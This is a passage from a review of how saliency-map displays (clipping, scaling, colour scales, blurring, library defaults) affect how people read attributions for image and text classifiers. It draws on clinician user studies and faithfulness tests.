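In a third study, Schuff and colleagues showed 60 people real integrated-gradients attributions. Each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary colouring, 50 with bar charts, and 50 with colours adjusted to offset the misreadings expected from the first study. The bar charts removed the effect of word length, as expected, since every bar had the same width, but most of the other effects remained. For example, people still judged a word partly by its rank within the sentence, even though the bars had a fixed top and bottom to compare it with. The adjusted colours stopped the ratings from drifting as the session went on, but they distorted the effect of word length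 in a new way.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect of word length in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They used sentences from Wikipedia, with random shades for 64 participants and attributions based on Shapley values for another 36. The colour of neighbouring words had an effect too. With random shades, a strong colour on "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a unit, while a strong colour on an unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. Neighbours also mattered with the Shapley values, but the influence within a phrase came from the word on the right instead of the left, so the details may depend on the attributions.

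Read literally, the 2019 claim is about bare numbers, which neither team tested. Numbers would presumably remove the effect of coloured area, as the bars did, but they seem much less likely to stop people from substituting their own opinion about which words are important. The claim is too optimistic for the coloured text that people actually see.

Both text studies measured how people perceived an explanation, without having them use it to make a decision. Their advantage over the studies of pictures is that a word has clear boundaries and exactly one attribution, so the researchers could compare what a person was shown with what that person reported. Someone reading a heatmap of a picture has no such unit and must also decide which pixels belong together, so there is little reason to expect fewer misreadings there.

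### Cleaner maps and more trust

Changing the network can also make a map look cleaner. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared plain-gradient maps from three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to make the network fail. The third had adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Ordinary training gave speckled maps, adversarial training gave sparser ones, and adding the blurring layer made them more coherent.

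Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated the maps without knowing which network each came from. The 20 images were small pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether they trusted the classification on the strength of it. They also saw the three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible one:

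| Training | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, photographs | Enough information | Trust | Most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, with blurring | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Bhusal and colleagues present the trust ratings as a success for their method. But participants put more trust in the two networks that are about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, which is a little alarming. The accuracy columns come from a separate part of the paper.

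That is more reasonable than it sounds. Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool. Under deliberate attack, the adversarially trained network still classified 54% of the photographs correctly, compared with 5% for the ordinary one. The new plain-gradient maps also scored about the same as the old ones or better on a test of faithfulness based on removing the highest-ranked pixels. But the participants knew none of this and could judge only by how the map looked, and a tidy map doesn't necessarily mean that the network is usually right.

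Because the attributions changed along with the picture, the experiment can't show what smoothing a finished map would do. Blurring the speckled map might have raised trust too, without any change to the network, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't measure whether people's trust was justified for individual images.

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied models that compare pictures with text. Users can request a heatmap for any word, but these maps often highlight the wrong thing, such as a dog when the user has asked for "cat". The researchers' method removes from the request whatever it shares with related words. In a study, 200 participants looked at a heatmap and said which class the model was focusing on. The researchers knew the correct answer because they had requested the map themselves. Participants' accuracy, confidence and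 trust all improved with the new method.

This experiment also changed the attributions, so it doesn't show how the display affects what people conclude. The task would suit a study of displays, because researchers could show the same map with and without clipping, or in different colours, and still mark every answer right or wrong.

### Clinicians with and without a map

Studies with clinicians more often compare showing a map with showing no map or a different kind of explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 37 of the studies it covered (72.5%) used heatmaps and similar attribution displays. Clinicians generally rated them well. In one of the more reliable studies, 97 clinicians from several specialties found Grad-CAM maps easy to understand and trustworthy.

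The review found less benefit where researchers had measured diagnoses. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The map added only 0.8 percentage points to the accuracy achieved with the prediction, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. If every change turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one or the reverse, the maps changed only about 2% of the diagnoses. A better display would therefore probably make little difference, unless the original display was the reason the maps had so little influence.

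Ratings aren't always favourable either. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared heatmaps with bounding boxes, which are plain rectangles around a suspected finding, and with no explanation at all. Heatmaps got the lowest average ratings:

| Statement | Bounding box | No explanation | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is understandable | 3.67 | 3.24 | 2.73 |
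| It helps with a faster diagnosis | 3.36 | 2.64 | 2.06 |
| It is usable in practice | 3.55 | 2.64 | 2.42 |

The paper concludes that heatmaps slow diagnosis down. The ratings show only that people think so, since they are opinions and not measured times.

Surgeons were also unimpressed in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, where the saliency map had the lowest satisfaction score of several kinds of explanation. One complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Another objected that the map concentrated on the most obvious anatomical boundaries and neglected the areas next to them, which are the most dangerous in an operation. Both complaints are about missing information. A new colour scale or cutoff wouldn't show the model's confidence, but it might reveal the neighbouring areas if their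 attributions were too weak to see.

In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, specialists who interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heatmap in 45.8% of cases and agreed with it perfectly in 22.2%. Here too, we can't tell from the rates whether the AI, the attribution method or the display caused the disagreement.

A pilot study measured how marks on an image change the way people search it. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. The radiologists believed the boxes came from an AI, but the researchers had set them up so that a fixed share was wrong. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner. They then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray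 and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra time may be because the radiologists were seeing the images for the first time.

Correct boxes improved all three radiologists' accuracy, but false or missing boxes sharply reduced one radiologist's accuracy. It fell from 58% to 17% on 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, and from 67% to 17% on 12 X-rays with a lesion that had no box. The other two were much less affected by false boxes, and both did slightly better on the lesions without a box. The percentages are rough, with only three readers and so few images, but they suggest that an average can hide large differences in how closely people follow what is on the screen. That may be one reason radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*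 wanted to form their own impression before switching a heatmap on.

### Changed judgements and changed decisions

Changing the display can alter how people judge the same attributions. It changed which map ophthalmologists preferred, how closely people's answers tracked the overlap between a map and an object, and whether a word's length affected how important it seemed. These results come from different tasks and different kinds of reader, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one experiment.

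There is much less evidence about decisions. Hong and colleagues found a small improvement, but they studied a program that detects abnormalities. Labarta and colleagues studied attribution maps and found no difference, but the task was too hard for their participants. None of these experiments took one set of gradient attributions, changed only the display, and showed that people made more correct decisions. Part of the reason may be that some experiments were too small. Hong and colleagues needed 3,735 readings to detect a difference of about three percentage points, while the ophthalmologists made only 276 judgements.

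No one has yet run such an experiment, and a preference for tidy pictures is a doubtful guide to what helps a diagnosis. The ophthalmologists liked outlines even though outlines missed more features, and the trainee radiologists found the fewest abnormalities with outlines. The comparison is loose, because the two kinds of outline came from different methods and served different tasks, but it is enough to justify the doubt.

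None of these experiments tested model developers, although finding faults is one of the main uses of saliency maps. For developers, a correct decision would be to notice that a network relies on something like the notch in the retinal photographs. Researchers could train a network with a known fault of this kind and count how many developers find it with each display. The best display for developers might differ from the one the ophthalmologists preferred, because developers would need to see the highlights that the doctors dismissed as irrelevant.

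## Competing standards for a faithful display

People who design displays of saliency maps disagree about what makes a display good. Some want brightness to be proportional to the attributions. Others want the display to show as much of the attribution as possible, to be clear, to match what an expert expects, or to help with a particular task. Improving a display by one of these standards often makes it worse by another. Users' needs may conflict too, and a developer looking for a fault may want the opposite of what a doctor confirming a diagnosis wants.

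### Four principles and where they conflict

Sundararajan and colleagues judge displays by the principles of graphical integrity, coverage, layer separation and morphological clarity. The last means that features should have a clear form, without visual noise. They added coverage themselves, while the other three were already standard in information design or computer vision.

Most changes to a display serve one principle at the expense of another, and their paper acknowledges most of these costs:

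| Change to the display | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the strongest values | Coverage | Integrity among the strongest pixels |
| Fill gaps and delete specks | Clarity | Integrity, and coverage of small features |
| Hide negative attributions | Clarity | Integrity, and coverage of evidence against the class |
| Turn the photograph grey | Separation of the map's colours from the photograph's | The photograph's own colours |
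| Draw only outlines | Clarity and layer separation | Integrity inside each outline |

The simplest display in the paper, introduced as the obvious way to achieve graphical integrity, keeps proportions only within each colour. It scales the two colours separately, giving the strongest positive attribution full green and the strongest negative one full red. If the extremes are +10 and −2, the −2 looks as strong as the +10.

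Coverage has a weakness of its own, because it counts pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues would have preferred to count features that a person can recognise, but pixels were easier to analyse. If nine large lesions held 95% of the attribution in a retinal map and one tiny lesion held the rest, a display could reach 95% coverage and still leave out the tiny lesion.

### Proportion as the eye sees it

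Graphical integrity is hard to achieve even with only two pixels, because perceived brightness doesn't rise in proportion to light. A common approximation is that it rises with the cube root, so a patch has to emit eight times as much light to look twice as bright. Screens partly compensate, since the light they emit rises roughly with the 2.2 power of the pixel value $v$. Together these give

$$\text{perceived brightness} \propto \left(v^{2.2}\right)^{1/3} \approx v^{0.73},$$

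which means that a pixel with twice the value looks about 1.7 times as bright.

A program could correct for this by raising the scaled attributions to the power of 1/0.73, or about 1.36, but this would darken the weak ones further. In the fireboat map, the pixel with a 25th of the largest attribution has a brightness of 10, which already looks black, and the correction would reduce it to 3. When attributions are this uneven, a display that matched human perception more closely would show even less of the map than the plain one. The match would still be inexact, because how bright a speck looks also depends on what surrounds it.

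### Clarity and expectation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the case for clarity by noting that a bar chart is easier to read than a scatter plot. But grouping the points into bars can hide something in the data or create a pattern that isn't there. Cleaning a saliency map carries the same risk, for instance when the network relies on a texture that looks like noise.

Papers sometimes treat clarity as evidence that a method is better. Singla and colleagues, who criticised multiplication by the image for artificially enhancing maps, defend their own method partly because it removes noise and makes the map more visually coherent with the object. Some of this tidiness comes from a penalty in the method that pushes small attributions to zero. They argue that a well-chosen penalty reflects how few pixels the network uses. They may be right, but a tidy map can't confirm it, because a strong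 enough penalty would produce one for any network.

Software pages can be more explicit about treating appearance as a goal. grad-cam's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the project page of a package for Grad-CAM and related methods, has a section on smoothing "to get nice looking CAMs". One option combines flipped, brightened and darkened copies of the image, which centres the map better on the object. The page also describes EigenCAM with the words "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". EigenCAM shows the main pattern in a layer's activity, which is the same whether the class is "dog" or "cat", so even a good-looking map can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

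How well a map matches human expectations is a measure of its plausibility. If displays are judged by this standard, maps that reveal faults in the network score badly. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a feature experts dismiss as irrelevant may be a real sign of disease that people have never learned to use. A designer who adjusts the display until experts stop objecting would hide both the network's faults and these unfamiliar signs.

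### Judging by eye

Adebayo and colleagues argue that looking at a saliency map can't establish whether it reflects the network. Their simplest argument uses an edge detector, a program that marks where neighbouring pixels differ, without any network or training data. They ran it on three photographs and placed the results beside saliency maps from Inception. Some of the saliency maps were strikingly similar to the edge pictures, which also highlighted features that seemed relevant to the class. The most similar maps, as measured by SSIM, came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also changed least when the network's weights were randomised.

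Highlighting the right things is not a good reason to trust a map, since a program that knows nothing about the network can highlight them too. A map that resembles edges could still be faithful, because networks do detect edges, and a faithful map of a network that relied on them would look like an edge picture.

The obvious response is to replace the eye with a numerical test, but the numbers depend on many of the same choices. In the randomisation test, the rank correlation for the same integrated-gradients maps went to zero with signs and stayed high without them. A test of location by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, shows how much a blur can matter. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For a map of one photograph's class, the score is

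$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution in that photograph}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

Only positive attributions count toward the score. A map that spreads them evenly over the grid scores 0.25, and a map with all of them in the correct photograph scores 1.

Suppose four pixels in the right photograph have attributions of +3, −1, +3 and −1, four in another photograph have +1, −3, +1 and −3, and all the rest are zero. The positive totals are 6 and 2, so the score is 0.75. If a blur first averages each neighbouring pair, the four pixels in the right photograph all become +1 and the four in the other all become −1. The score rises to 1, although the attribution method and the network have not changed.

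Something similar happened with real maps. In the network VGG11, pixel-level integrated gradients were poor at locating the right photograph in a grid 448 pixels wide, but after a blur with a window 257 pixels wide, they did better than Grad-CAM. Blurring also helped gradient times input in VGG11, but not in ResNet18 or in a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values inside a network. Rao and colleagues suggest that this step scrambles the signs of contributions, so that neighbouring ones no longer add up to anything meaningful.

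Another version of the test can identify attributions that are certainly wrong. The network processes each of the four photographs separately and has a separate output for each, so each output depends on only one photograph. Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Blurring lowered their scores slightly by spreading attribution across the borders, onto pixels that could not have affected the output. This is a rare case of a display step producing a demonstrable error. The test can't show which pixels matter within the right photograph.

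### Whole collections instead of chosen examples

A few example pictures can make almost any method look good or bad, depending on who selects them. Rao and colleagues propose a display that summarises the maps for a whole collection:

1. Compute a map for every grid, always for the photograph in the top left corner.
2. Sort the maps from the highest score $L$ to the lowest.
3. Divide them into the top 2%, the next 3%, two large groups of 45%, the next 3% and the bottom 2%.
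4. Average the maps in each group and show the six averages in a row.

The outer groups are small because most methods behaved consistently over the middle of the range and differed at the extremes. Rao and colleagues also show individual maps from the best and worst groups beside the averages. They always take the map in the middle of its group, which prevents them from choosing a flattering example.

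The display revealed failures that a few good pictures could have hidden. In the test with separate photographs, every grid had the same class at the top left and bottom right. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs, although only the one at the top left could have influenced the score. RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, located the correct photograph well for about half of the grids and gave noisy maps for the others. In the ordinary grid test, every method displayed did poorly on some inputs. Some of these poor results may still be faithful maps, because a network's score for one breed of dog may depend on another breed elsewhere in the grid.

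The averages only make sense because the right photograph is always in the same corner. In ordinary photographs the object's position varies, so the average of a thousand maps would probably be a blob near the centre. Averaging also evens out the speckle, which makes a noisy method look smoother than any map a user will see. The rule for choosing examples is easier to apply to ordinary photographs, because a paper could rank its maps by any stated score and show one from the middle and one from near the bottom.

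### Which question the map answers

Judging a display by its usefulness for a task avoids some of these conflicts, because it allows different displays for readers with different needs. Adebayo and colleagues give a rule for applying this standard to attribution methods. Every method has invariances, which are changes to the data or the network that leave its map the same. A method is unsuitable for any task that depends on noticing one of those changes.

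A display can't support a task that depends on a difference it hides. An absolute-value display stays the same if every attribution changes sign, so it can't help someone separate evidence for a disease from evidence against it. A display scaled to its own maximum stays the same if every attribution shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so it can't help someone compare responses across patients. A thresholded mask stays the same however strong the attributions inside it become. Designers can apply this rule without judging which picture looks best, but they have to state the task first.

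Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that users' questions are more specific than most maps allow. They classify explanations in two ways. An explanation can concern one answer alone or compare it with an alternative, and it can be about a single class or a group of classes:

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One answer alone | Why "sports car"? | Why "car"? |
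| Compared with an alternative | Why "sports car" and not "convertible"? | Why "car" and not "truck"? |

Mixed questions are possible too, such as why "sports car" and not any other kind of car. The simplest way to compare two classes with gradients is to subtract one map from the other. Suppose a pixel on a wheel has a gradient of 5 for "sports car" and 5 for "convertible", and a pixel on the roof has 2 and −3. The wheel is brighter than the roof in the ordinary map for "sports car", 5 to 2, but after subtraction the wheel is 0 and the roof is 5. Both maps are correct, but someone who mistakes one for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about the wheel.

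To test maps that answer such questions, Elisha and colleagues turned the highest-ranked pixels black, from 10% of the image up to 90%, and recorded the probabilities. For a comparison between the predicted class $A$ and an alternative $B$, they started from a map of why the network might choose $B$ over $A$. With $x_\alpha$ for the image after the top fraction $\alpha$ of that map has turned black, the score is the area under the curve of

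$$P_A(x_\alpha) - P_B(x_\alpha)$$

as $\alpha$ increases. If the map has found the evidence for "convertible", removing it should leave "sports car" further ahead. Three other scores cover comparisons within and between groups, and single groups. These tests use only the order of the pixels, so per-image scaling has no effect on them. The sign still matters, because a ranking by absolute value would also remove evidence for "sports car".

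For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the score was 13.5 for integrated gradients, 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 25.1 for Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which some of the same researchers had developed. On CDROP, an older measure for comparing two classes, IIA came only third. Elisha and colleagues reasonably object that the older measures need a threshold that assumes many pixels are exactly zero, when many maps have hardly any zeros. But they return to judging maps by eye when they argue that CDROP may be at fault because IIA's third place doesn't fit how focused its maps look.

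The four scores don't involve readers, so they can't show whether people notice what a map is meant to explain. The proposal's classification is more immediately useful, since a caption such as "sports car rather than convertible" is easy to add and would prevent the mistake about the wheel.

### What software does by default

Many people never choose a standard and accept their software's default settings. The *Saliency Library*, from the Google research group PAIR, contains the code for SmoothGrad. PAIR last changed the library in March 2024 and has archived it, but it remains available. Captum and Zennit are libraries for PyTorch, a widely used system for building neural networks. MathWorks' *Compare Gradient Attribution Maps* (2020) is example code for the MATLAB programming environment. The display settings given below for the grad-cam package come from a copy of its code in AiTLAS,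 a toolbox for analysing satellite images. Another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has the same colour and blending settings.

| Software | Combining channels | Sign | Clipping and scaling | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, greyscale function | Sum of absolute values | Dropped | Caps at a percentile, then scales from 0 to 1 | Greyscale |
| Captum | Signed sum | Dropped after adding | Caps the strongest values, which hold 2% of the total | White to blue |
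| Zennit | User's choice | User's choice | No clipping; stretches from smallest to largest | Blue, white, red |
| MathWorks | Sum of absolute values | Dropped | No clipping mentioned; rescales from 0 to 1 | White to red |
| grad-cam, for Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps | Positive only | No clipping; stretches from smallest to largest | Rainbow, blended equally with the photograph |

PAIR's library also has a signed display, and its documentation recommends the greyscale display only when the sign isn't important. But the documentation's example applies the greyscale function to integrated gradients, whose sign usually matters.

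Similar-looking settings can have very different effects. Captum's default caps the pixels that hold the top 2% of the total attribution, while a cap at the 99th percentile affects the top 1% of pixels. In the fireboat map, the top 500 pixels hold 7.7% of the attribution, so the top 2% of the attribution lies in at most about 130 pixels. A cap at the 99th percentile of a million pixels would affect about 10,000. Captum's default would therefore leave most of a map like this one nearly as dark as the plain display does.

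Giving the signed gradients of the four-pixel example to three of these programs produces three different maps. For Zennit, the user is assumed to add up the signed channels first, and for MATLAB, the rescaling is assumed to send the smallest value to 0:

| Pixel | Signed sum | Captum | Zennit | MathWorks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | White | Pale red | Full red |
| B | +9 | Strong blue | Full red | Medium red |
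| C | −12 | Full blue | Full blue | Strong red |
| D | +1 | Almost white | Pale red | White |

Pixel A is absent from the first map, looks like weak evidence for the class in the second, and looks like the most important pixel in the third. The colours can also confuse readers, because blue stands for size in Captum but for negative values in Zennit. Someone used to Zennit might read Captum's strong blue at B as evidence against the class, even though B's summed gradient is positive. A legend would prevent this, but Captum omits the colour bar and title by default.

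Seldon's Alibi Explain has the same default sign and clipping settings as Captum. SignXAI keeps the sign, caps at the 99th percentile of the absolute values and centres a blue-to-red scale on zero. TorchCAM, another Grad-CAM package, uses the same rainbow scale as grad-cam but a blending weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 (Fernandez, 2020, *Source code for torchcam.utils*). Readers cannot tell which of these settings were used from a caption that gives only "integrated gradients" or "Grad-CAM".

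### Proposed remedies

The easiest remedy is to state every display setting. Sundararajan and colleagues call for transparency about these choices, and their figure of an indigo bunting lists the display's parameters beside the bird. But their paper describes the clipping of the retinal maps in two different ways. According to a figure caption, values below the 30th percentile are raised to the value at that percentile, but in the account of the experiment they are set to zero. If the lower and upper limits were 1 and 5 and the program divided by the upper one, pixels below the lower limit would appear at 20% of full brightness under the first description and black under the second.

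Commercial documentation can be ambiguous too. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* says that its upper clipping limit excludes attributions above a given percentile. Read literally, this means the limit removes the strongest pixels from the highlighted area, but clipping normally keeps them at full strength. A formula or a few lines of code would resolve such ambiguities.

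A display should also name the class, give the predicted score and say which signs it shows. The indigo bunting figure gives the label and the score, and the MATLAB example prints both above its photograph of a dog. The dog is a Tibetan terrier, but the network called it an English setter, so the maps explain a mistake. Without the label, a reader who knows dogs would probably take the highlighted fur as the network's evidence for a Tibetan terrier. No one seems to have tested either this remedy or the full statement of settings on readers, though both are hard to argue against.

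Showing the signed map first and hiding negative attributions only if they prove redundant is also untested. Google Cloud does the reverse by default, showing only positive attributions, as outlines. Users must request the negative ones, which the documentation recommends for debugging. This default suits developers less well than it suits readers like the ophthalmologists, who preferred outlines to the clipped map.

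Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a slider for clipping after the doctors' reactions suggested that the maps had been clipped too much. Their experiment shows that the amount of clipping matters to readers, but it didn't test whether a slider helps, because the doctors compared two fixed settings. There is reason to be cautious about sliders, since people in the study by Zhao and colleagues accepted the cutoffs that made a map fit the object. Google Cloud's documentation shows the same map at several fixed levels, from "highly predictive only" to "almost all". Showing all the levels together might be safer than a slider, since the reader can't stop at the one that looks right.

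Using the same scale for all images makes brightness comparable from one map to the next. Tětková and colleagues demonstrated this with maps of barley grains, but they didn't test what people concluded from the pictures. Papers often assume instead that each map is scaled separately. Singla and colleagues, for example, remark that multiplying a map by a constant doesn't affect the visualization, which is true only if the program scales each map separately.

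The last remedy is to show the trained network's map beside one from a network with random weights. This answers the edge-detector argument, because readers can see how much of the picture appears without anything the network has learned. The MATLAB example does this for three methods, and only the plain gradient map changes much. However, even its most heavily randomised network has new weights in just two layers near the output, so some of the similarity between the maps may come from the trained layers below. The example also rescales each map separately, which hides any difference in strength. A fairer comparison would randomise the whole network and use one scale for both maps. Researchers have measured the similarity of such pairs many times, but no one seems to have tested whether seeing both maps helps readers recognise an explanation they shouldn't trust.
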